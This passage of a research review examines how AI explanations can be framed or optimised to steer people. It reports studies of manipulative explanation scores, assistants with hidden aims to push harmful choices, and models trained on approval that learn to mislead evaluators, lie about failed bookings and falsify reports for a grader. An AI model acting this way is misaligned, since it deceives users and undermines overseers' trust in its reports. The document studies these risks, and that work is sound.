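the probability of each decision given what the person saw. Training sets the weights to make the decisions that people actually took as probable as possible. The network also receives each feature multiplied by its score, because a high score may draw people's attention to that feature.

The network correctly predicted a modest 65% to 79% of the decisions left out of its training, depending on the task. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, a rule that always predicted agreement with the AI would have been right 73% of the time. Li and Yin do not compare their network with such a rule.

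With the trained network, they could search for an explanation that favours a target decision d\*. The search looks for new scores e′ that

maximise P_w(d\* | x, m, e′), subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(m).

The condition is that the scores must still add up to support the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it. The search starts from random scores, calculates how a small change in each would alter the network's predicted probability of d\*, and adjusts them all in the direction that raises it. It repeats this until the probability reaches about 90%, or for at most 100 rounds. Li and Yin ran each search five times and showed people the average of the resulting scores.

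The search chooses scores only for their predicted effect on the person. It never uses the AI that made the recommendation, so the scores are not even a slanted account of that AI's reasons. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and the search is meant to steer the person towards the opposite answer. The scores must still favour the higher income overall, but the search can make the case for it look weak, for example by giving her working hours a large negative score.

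### Biased decisions and better ones

Li and Yin first chose targets that would make decisions unfair. In the income task, the target was "more than $50,000" for every man and "less" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not" for white defendants. For the texts, the targets were "biased" for Democratic-leaning snippets and "not biased" for Republican-leaning ones, and "toxic" for attacks on white people and "not toxic" for attacks on Black people.

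Between 65 and 92 new participants per task saw the altered explanations, and groups of 59 to 89 saw the ordinary LIME or SHAP ones. The researchers gave all participants in a task the same recommendations and compared the errors they made about each social group. In the income task, for example, a false positive is a person with a low income whom a participant judges to have a high one. If participants treat men and women alike, the false positive rates for the two should be similar.

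Li and Yin then used the same method to improve decisions. Their new target was a combination of people's unaided judgement and the AI's recommendation, because the combination was generally more accurate than either alone. Between 46 and 84 participants per task saw these explanations. The table compares both kinds of altered explanation with the ordinary ones.

| Task | Aim: biased decisions | Aim: better decisions |
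|---|---|---|
| Income | Less fair on false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly more accurate |
| Reoffending | Less fair on false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly more accurate |
| Biased text | Less fair on false negatives (p < 0.01) | Significantly more accurate |
| Toxic text | Weak evidence of unfairness (p < 0.1) | No significant difference |

Participants already judged more than 80% of the toxic texts correctly with ordinary explanations, so there was little room for improvement. Li and Yin report significance levels in the text but show effect sizes only in charts. They also did not include a group that saw random scores, which would have shown how much of the change came from the search and how much from losing a genuine explanation. However, random scores alone are unlikely to make people more accurate.

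The explanations meant to help people acted as a hidden second recommendation. The system had computed an answer that was usually better than the AI's, and could have shown it openly. Participants never saw this answer, so they could not question it, and when it was wrong, the explanation pushed them towards a mistake. The technique is the same for both aims, and whether it counts as manipulation even when it helps people depends on the definition.

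Participants did not seem to notice that the explanations had been altered. They rated them about as transparent, useful and easy to understand as the ordinary ones, and trusted the AI about as much. The evidence is indirect, since each person saw only one kind of explanation and the survey didn't ask whether anything looked wrong. But it suggests that a company couldn't rely on satisfaction surveys to detect tampering with its explanations.

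### From scores to written reasons

Li and Yin acknowledge that their results cover only explanations made of scores. Their search doesn't transfer directly to written reasons because a sentence can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a score can. A developer could instead have an LLM write many reasons and use a model of human behaviour to select among them.

For the income and reoffending tasks in *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a short argument about how each feature of a case might support the AI's recommendation. GPT-4 had no access to the AI's workings, so these were plausible justifications, not the AI's real reasons. In a first experiment, participants saw the arguments all at once, one at a time, or not at all. Neither way of showing the arguments significantly improved accuracy.

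The researchers then trained a model on how people had reacted to the arguments, and used it to decide which argument, if any, to show next. In a second experiment, people shown the model's selections decided more accurately, overrelied less and saw fewer arguments than people shown arguments chosen in other ways. Because GPT-4 had written every argument to support the AI, the model presumably reduced overreliance by leaving out convincing arguments when the AI was likely to be wrong.

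This is emphasis framing done by an algorithm, and it is the best evidence that Li and Yin's approach also works for written reasons. The evidence covers only the selection of arguments, because the algorithm did not write any to suit its predictions. The researchers also aimed only to help people.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could steer people toward harmful choices in ordinary conversation. The 233 participants each faced three imaginary problems. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the others chose how to handle emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. For each problem, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be harmful in some way. One harmful tracker was cheap to buy but had subscription fees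 that would eventually exceed the budget.

Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One was instructed to help the user impartially. Another was instructed to steer the user covertly towards one of the harmful options, with 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

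| Type of decision | Assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The percentages are shares of decisions, and moves to a harmful option include switches from another harmful option. The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. A hidden aim raised the share of harmful moves by about 30 percentage points in both settings. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for each person making three decisions.

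The list of tactics made no detectable difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough by itself, but their comparison does not quite show this. The assistant without the list also had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and weak points before replying, and had the user's personality test results. A fairer test of a hidden aim alone would leave these out.

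Most participants found the assistants with a hidden aim helpful (76% to 87%, depending on the group). When the researchers invited comments on the financial assistants, signs of influence were mentioned by 13% of participants whose assistant had only a hidden aim, 29% of those whose assistant also had tactics, and none of those with the neutral assistant. In the emotional setting, the shares were 8%, 10% and 3%, respectively. These figures may be too low because the researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives.

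Framing was only part of this influence. The assistant with tactics made up information in about 4% of its replies on financial decisions and 2% on emotional ones. It more often drew attention away from a drawback (23% and 14%) or presented a drawback as a benefit (16% and 9%), both forms of emphasis framing. Its most common tactic was to associate the harmful option with pleasant feelings.

The choices were hypothetical, and participants might have been more careful with their own money. The assistants also learned nothing from the participants. The researchers gave them their aim in written instructions. The experiment therefore shows how well an LLM can steer people when told to, but not whether ordinary training could produce the same behaviour.

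### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate or compare a model's answers. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model to predict how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

The reward model has much the same role as Li and Yin's neural network. It predicts how people will respond to a text, and training searches for text that gets the desired response. Here the developer wants approval because it usually goes with quality, and has no wish to mislead anyone. But people also approve of some wrong answers. If a model is right with probability p, and people approve of a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then

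approval = p·r + (1 − p)·w.

Training can raise approval by making the model right more often, or by making its wrong answers more convincing. For example, a model that is right half the time, with 80% approval for right answers and 45% for wrong ones, would have an overall approval of 62.5%. If training raised approval of wrong answers to 70%, overall approval would rise to 75%, even though the model would still be right only half the time.

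Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this pattern in two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The second language model wrote computer programs. The researchers rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

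The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge the models' work from before and after training. These evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. The table also shows how often evaluators accepted wrong work, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

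| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable, so people lost a useful warning sign, as the work of Kim, Vaughan and colleagues on contradictory explanations would predict. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

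### A flaw in the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious problems in the code behind these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the language model in training. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. As a result, the language model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

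Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. When they gave both models the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back, accuracy stayed close to chance. They also found that the code had truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

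According to the critics, Wen's team considered the limited information a deliberate part of the design, since real raters have limited information too. But the original paper doesn't mention it, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about normal RLHF. They are better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its grader can check the facts, which may be true of very hard questions.

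Chandna and colleagues did not test all of the original claim. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they cannot say whether the remaining wrong answers in their version became more convincing, which can happen even as a model becomes more accurate. They also did not retrain the programming model or test the other reward model. They accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

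### Learning which users to mislead

Feedback from users, such as a thumbs up after a chat, creates an additional risk because a model can use what a user has written to adapt to that person. It usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers. Li and Yin's network had no information about individuals either, so it could only learn what moves people on average.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs up or down from another LLM playing the user. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky actions and questions about politics. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.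 The booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and gave a thumbs down when told about it.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward encouragement of a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Even such a small group is enough because training rewards the model for telling the two kinds of user apart. Suppose a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as −1, and that 98 of 100 users reward good advice while two reward encouragement. Giving everyone good advice scores 96, encouraging everyone scores −96, and giving the 98 good advice while encouraging the other two scores 100.

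Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent it, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another LLM remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The remark about the weather may be true, which makes this kind of emphasis framing harder to catch than a lie.

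Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance which behaviour those users would reward. Their experiment therefore shows how training responds to such feedback, but not how common the feedback is. Real people with the same weaknesses might also be harder to identify than the simulated users, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent. However, the researchers report that the exact form of these hints did not matter.

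### Learning to please the grader

Later work has looked for signs that models learn a general habit of pursuing whatever earns reward. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so. They trained it to do this so they could test ways of detecting the behaviour, so their result does not show that normal training produces it.

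Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a real training run. They tested how much each version's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

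Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which they needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader rewards, even against its developer's stated wishes. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to regulators. Again, the two copies of the late version differed much more than the two copies of the early version. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers,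 though the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks. Preferences changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and developers without mentioning a grader, so later versions were not simply more responsive to everything in the documents.

Nobody in this study read an explanation and made a decision, and most of the tests involved coding. The versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so they may behave differently from the model OpenAI released. The connection with framing is an inference. If people or programs grade explanations by how convincing they seem, a model that pursues the grader's approval has an incentive to make its explanations convincing, true or not. The same model might explain itself honestly in a test because it predicts that honesty will score well, but less reliably when it predicts that something else will earn the reward.

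## When does framing an explanation become manipulation?

Every explanation has to be worded somehow, so an AI's choice of wording can't be manipulative in itself, even though choosing words for their effect on people seems manipulative. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a similar point about "nudges", their term for subtle influences that steer people towards better choices without forcing them. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. If the layout will influence customers anyway, it seems harmless to put fruit there instead of cake. By the same argument, a developer might as well use whichever wording leads patients to accept good treatments.

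The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers this argument with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. Likewise, having to choose some wording for an explanation does not justify every reason for choosing a particular one.

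The story shows only that inevitability does not excuse deliberate framing. Such framing could still be acceptable for other reasons, since the surgeon may want to help the patient, whereas Jones wanted to harm his rival. Whether it is acceptable depends on what manipulation is and why it is wrong.

### What counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) describes manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Framing can fit this account well, since people seldom notice that another wording would have changed their minds.

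However, some tactics that people call manipulative, such as nagging and guilt trips, are obvious to the target. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator only needs to hide the intention behind the influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes that intention clear.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defined manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of three ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. A guilt trip is manipulative because the speaker tries to make someone feel guiltier than the situation warrants. A true statement can also be manipulative if the speaker uses it to draw attention to something unimportant, which makes the account useful for judging emphasis framing.

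This definition fits pressure less well. Someone who gives in to nagging to get peace may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In later work, Noggle argues that such people still make a mistake, because they act against their better judgement.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulators must themselves regard the state of mind they try to produce as faulty. In Noggle's 1996 account, they must. Others ask whether the state really is faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks. The difference matters for an AI that predicts how people will react but has no view about how afraid they ought to be.

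Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by AI along four axes:

- Incentive is whether the system gains by changing what people do. A system that recommends videos, for example, may gain by making its users more predictable.
- Intent does not require consciousness. In a definition that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) quote in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
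- Covertness is whether people are unaware of the influence.
- Harm is whether the influence leaves people worse off.

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. For a chatbot trained on users' ratings, the diagram would show that its answer affects the user's opinion, which in turn affects its reward. The incentive to influence that opinion is stronger when doing so takes little effort, as it does for an LLM that can easily reword a sentence.

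Intent is harder to establish when nobody told the system to influence people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent can also be inferred from what the designers or users wanted, the product's purpose, or foreseeable effects.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An influence is more manipulative if, for example, it exploits someone's vulnerabilities, is not transparent or has effects the person does not want. Cohen also argues that much manipulation is harmless, such as calming a nervous guest to make a conversation go more smoothly.

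### A treatment described as a loss

Suppose an AI correctly judges that a patient should take a drug to prevent strokes, given her health and her own priorities. Among 100 patients like her, 30 will have a stroke within ten years without the drug and 20 will have one with it. The AI could use either of two sentences:

- Taking the drug raises your chance of avoiding a stroke from 70% to 80%.
- Refusing the drug raises your chance of a stroke from 20% to 30%.

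The two sentences state the same fact. The AI predicts from the patient's past decisions that she has a 50% chance of agreeing after the first sentence and a 90% chance after the second. It uses the second for that reason and does not tell her why.

The table shows what the three accounts imply for this case and three variations, assuming that the AI's training rewarded it when patients agreed.

| Version of the case | Hidden influence? | Manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account? | Axes on which it looks manipulative |
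|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right and hides its reason | Yes | Only if it tries to cause undue fear | Incentive, intent, covertness |
| AI is right and discloses its reason | No | Only if it tries to cause undue fear | Incentive, intent |
| AI is right and shows both wordings | No | No | Incentive |
| AI is wrong and hides its reason | Yes | Only if it tries to cause undue fear or knows it is wrong | All four |

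In the original case, it is unclear how much fear is too much. The loss wording might make the patient more afraid than a ten-point difference in risk warrants. But the gain wording might have left her too relaxed, in which case the loss wording brings her closer to a suitable level of concern. Both sentences give the same statistics, so we can't use them to tell which is true.

Other accounts discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give clearer answers. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators disregard whether their method shows people good reasons to do what the manipulators want. The AI fits this description well because it would have used the other sentence if it had predicted that sentence would get more agreement. Massimo Renzo's account also covers people who do the right thing for the wrong reason, so the good outcome would not rule out manipulation. But Anne Barnhill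 defines manipulation as influence that typically works against the target's self-interest, which would make this case hard to count as manipulation.

With the loss wording, 90 of 100 such patients would take the drug instead of 50, which would prevent four strokes. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. That view would find nothing wrong with the AI's choice, but it would also mean that nobody could wrong people by manipulating them for their own good. A more common view is that manipulation is usually wrong to some degree, but a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. Even then, it would be better to get the same benefit honestly.

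The AI could instead tell the patient that it mentioned strokes because doing so makes her more likely to agree. The influence would then no longer be hidden. If she changes her mind, the wording probably depended on secrecy. If she still agrees, she may be content with the decision, but she may also still be too afraid, because knowing where a fear came from does not always remove it. Disclosure therefore addresses the objection about hidden influence better than Noggle's concern about undue fear.

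A general notice that the service personalises its messages would help the patient less, because she could not tell from it which sentences the AI had chosen for their effect on her.

Showing both wordings goes further, because the AI can no longer use the difference between them to steer patients, except perhaps by choosing which comes first. But it may also lead to more strokes. If 70 of 100 patients agreed after seeing both, there would be two more strokes than with the loss wording alone. Anyone who prefers showing both has to accept that some patients will make a worse choice when the AI steers them less.

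Now suppose the AI is wrong because the patient has a bleeding problem that is missing from her records, and the drug would do her more harm than good. The AI uses the same sentence for the same reason. On Noggle's 1996 account, the error does not make the AI's behaviour manipulative, because an honest mistake is not an attempt to deceive. On accounts where manipulation depends on whether the resulting state of mind is actually faulty, the error might make it manipulative, because the patient now has a false belief about what is good for her.

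The mistake also shows a practical problem with allowing hidden framing whenever the AI is right, because the AI cannot tell when it is wrong. The patient's reluctance may be the last safeguard, for example if she remembers that a similar drug once made her ill. If the AI's predictions still hold, half of such patients would refuse the harmful drug after the gain wording, but only one in ten after the loss wording. The same concern applies to the altered scores that Li and Yin used to make people's decisions more accurate.

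### When an optimiser picks the frame

A possible defence of the loss wording is that it gives the patient useful information. On the information-leakage account, people's wording often reveals what they believe, so it can be reasonable to respond to it. A doctor who talks about strokes instead of stroke-free years may be worried about the patient.

Suppose that doctors use the loss wording with 80% of urgent cases and 30% of other cases, and that half of all cases are urgent. A patient who hears the loss wording from a doctor should put the chance that her case is urgent at

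0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%.

This inference works only because doctors use the loss wording more often when a case is urgent. The AI chooses the wording that is most likely to make the patient agree. If it uses the loss wording with 90% of patients, whether or not their cases are urgent, the calculation becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 50%.

The wording then carries no information about urgency. A patient who responds to the AI as she would to a doctor still arrives at 73%, so a true sentence has misled her. Her inference was reasonable, because it would have been correct if a doctor had chosen the words. This fits Renzo's view that manipulation can use people's ability to reason instead of bypassing it.

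The AI's wording may still reveal which option it favours, but its recommendation already does that. Otherwise, the wording mainly shows that the AI expects this patient to respond to losses. Telling her this would help because she could stop treating the wording as a sign of urgency. But if people learn that many AIs choose words this way, they may also start to ignore the wording of an AI that mentions losses only when a case is urgent.

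The defence is therefore stronger for an AI whose wording depends on the facts of the case than for one whose wording depends on the listener. In many systems, the wording will depend on both. For example, an AI might use the loss wording more often for urgent cases and for patients who respond to it. Its wording would then give some indication of urgency, but less than a patient is likely to assume.

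### The European Union's ban

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans some manipulative AI systems in Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
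3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the final text added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament.

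The European Commission does not take the word "purposefully" to require that somebody meant to manipulate people, although the word seems to imply this. The ban can still apply if a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learns them because they earn reward in RLHF. If the manipulation is incidental, the system can fall outside the ban, provided that the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

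The guidelines cite the EU consumer law principle that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. Developers therefore can't assume that a wording is lawful just because it is accurate. The guidelines also give the example of personalised manipulation, in which an AI uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages. They define an informed decision as one that requires knowing the options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's own behaviour.

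The patient in the treatment case lacks that last piece of knowledge unless the AI discloses why it used the loss wording. Her not knowing would count against the provider but would not be enough for a ban. When the AI is right, the patient benefits, so the fourth condition is not met, however secretly the AI steered her. When it is wrong, she could suffer serious bleeding, and the ban might apply. The authorities would then consider whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

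The third condition may also be hard to prove. An experiment can show that a wording changed people's decisions, but that alone doesn't show that it reduced their ability to decide. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs separate evidence. The guidelines require enough evidence that the distortion is likely, but not proof that it has already happened.

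Authorities will normally consider how the system affects an average member of the group it targets. If the AI tailors its influence to individuals, they can instead consider how it affected a particular person. Otherwise, averages could hide the effect of a system that steers only a few people, like the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users.

The ban does not cover ordinary lawful persuasion, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so researchers can study how people respond to manipulative explanations that a company could not lawfully use on its customers.

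### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules can apply even when framing causes no significant harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document on how its models should behave, told models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its examples of steering included psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints. It also told models not to mislead people by withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

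The ban on selective emphasis makes more sense as a ban on choosing the emphasis to serve an agenda, because no explanation can give every fact equal weight and a literal ban would rule out almost all of them. It is less clear whether an AI that steers a patient towards a treatment she needs has an agenda "of its own". But under the same passage, models were also supposed to support users' thinking without trying to influence their conclusions, and this AI is plainly trying to influence the patient's.

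Persuasion was acceptable if the user asked for it. When a user wrote that taxes were bad and challenged the model to change their mind, the approved response argued for taxes. The user knew the argument was one-sided.

Developers building products on OpenAI's models had more freedom. They could instruct a model to argue against affirmative action, even though users might not know about it. They could also override the default rule against misleading users, although some kinds of deception would break OpenAI's separate usage policies. A user could therefore encounter a hidden agenda that came from the developer rather than the model.

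OpenAI has since updated the document several times. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Secretly choosing the wording that gets a patient to agree would be hard to reconcile with that aim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice, so the more specific 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide.

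Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame things with compassion, but it must not create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution describes influencing someone in a way Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses that use Claude in their products may not direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency.

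The next table applies these rules to wordings from the experiments and to the treatment case. The answers are inferences from the rules, not official decisions.

| Wording | Would the EU AI Act ban it? | Would the developers' rules ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| "80% correct" or "20% wrong", the same for every user | No | No |
| A friendly tone with the same facts | No | No |
| Hedges or confident phrases added at random | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes, because they misstate the model's confidence |
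| Exaggerated, highly persuasive reasons | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes, unless the user asks for persuasion |
| Loss wording chosen secretly for its effect on one person | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes |
| Explanation scores altered to steer decisions | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes, even if decisions improve |
| An assistant with a hidden aim to steer users to harmful options | Only if the harm is significant | Yes, though OpenAI lets developers override some honesty rules |

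The developers' rules would therefore forbid some wordings that help people. The random hedges tested by Kim and colleagues made people's answers more accurate, but an AI that adds "I'm not sure" at random is not honest about its confidence. The EU ban, by contrast, would probably allow some wordings that mislead people but cause little harm. If an assistant steered someone towards the costly fitness tracker from Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the loss might be too small to count as significant harm, although the guidelines also consider how many people a system affects.

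Both sets of rules are easier to apply to a false statement than to a true one. A doctor might tell the patient that refusing the drug raises her risk of a stroke from 20% to 30%, choosing those words because her case is urgent. An AI might choose the same words because she is easily frightened. The developers' rules would allow the first reason and forbid the second, even though the wording is identical.

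## Can an AI be trained to frame explanations honestly, and how would anyone check?

Rules about why an AI chose a particular wording are hard to enforce by reading its explanations, because readers can't tell the reason from the text. Developers can instead change what training rewards, and auditors can measure how the wording affects people's decisions.

### What to reward

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and its developer can train it to use either of two wordings.

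| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the AI is right | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement when the AI is wrong | 80% | 40% |
| Overall agreement | 88% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 84% |

Training that rewards agreement would favour wording A, even though people who read it do worse than the AI would alone. Rewarding correct decisions instead would favour wording B. Ordinary feedback can come close to rewarding agreement, because raters and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests research into rewards that account for unwarranted certainty.

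Rewarding correct decisions can teach an AI to manipulate people, because the reward depends on what people decide and not on why. Suppose the AI learns to mention a false deadline whenever it is confident, and this raises agreement with its right advice from 90% to 98% without affecting agreement with its wrong advice. Correct decisions rise from 84% to 90.4%, so training reinforces the lie even though it manipulates people into making those decisions.

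A developer could add a constraint. One option is to maximise correct decisions subject to

|P(agree | chosen wording) − P(agree | both wordings)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap the developer will allow between people who see only the AI's wording and people who see the opposite wording too. In the stroke example, 90% of patients agreed after the loss wording, 50% after the gain wording and 70% after both. A limit of five points would rule out using either sentence alone. This constraint would not catch the false deadline if it appeared in both versions, so the developer would also need a rule that every statement be true and relevant. None of the training methods below includes such a limit on framing.

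### Rewarding what a reader concludes

Developers can also reward the accuracy of a reader's beliefs instead of the decision. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, to write paragraphs that help readers make good forecasts. After reading a paragraph, the reader gives a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model's reward is

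log f(y),

where f(y) is the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, y.

On average, this reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose a diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right. With natural logarithms, the average reward is −0.50 if a paragraph leaves the reader 80% sure, −0.93 if it leaves them 99% sure, and −0.59 if it leaves them 60% sure. The model therefore has no incentive to make readers surer than the evidence warrants, even of an answer that is probably right. But the reward doesn't depend on how readers reached their beliefs, so an invented anecdote that left them 80% sure would score as well as a good reason that did the same.

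Band and colleagues first had the model answer each question many times. Another LLM summarised the answers, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and the researchers trained the original model to write such summaries. They then applied the reward above, using a neural network to make the reader's forecasts because human forecasts would have cost too much.

People's forecasts were at least as accurate and much better calibrated when they read the finished model's paragraphs about trivia questions than when they read paragraphs from models trained only to be factually accurate. Simulated readers showed the same advantage on science and biomedical questions. The model also included confidence levels in biographies, although it had not written any in training. For example, it stated 75% confidence that one engineer had been a chief designer for Formula 1 teams like Ferrari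 and McLaren.

However, the researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, so the results may not apply to experts who use their own knowledge to catch errors. Some of the improvement in the biographies may also have come from the model making more imprecise claims, which are easier to get right.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a training signal based on whether a listener accepts or rejects an answer. An LLM wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second LLM, the listener, decided whether to accept each one. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge by the phrasing. They then trained models to prefer outcomes in this order:

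1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it.
2. The answer is right but the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong but the listener accepts it.

Five people then judged answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave before and after this training. The table leaves out questions whose answers the judges already knew.

| | Before training | After training |
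|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

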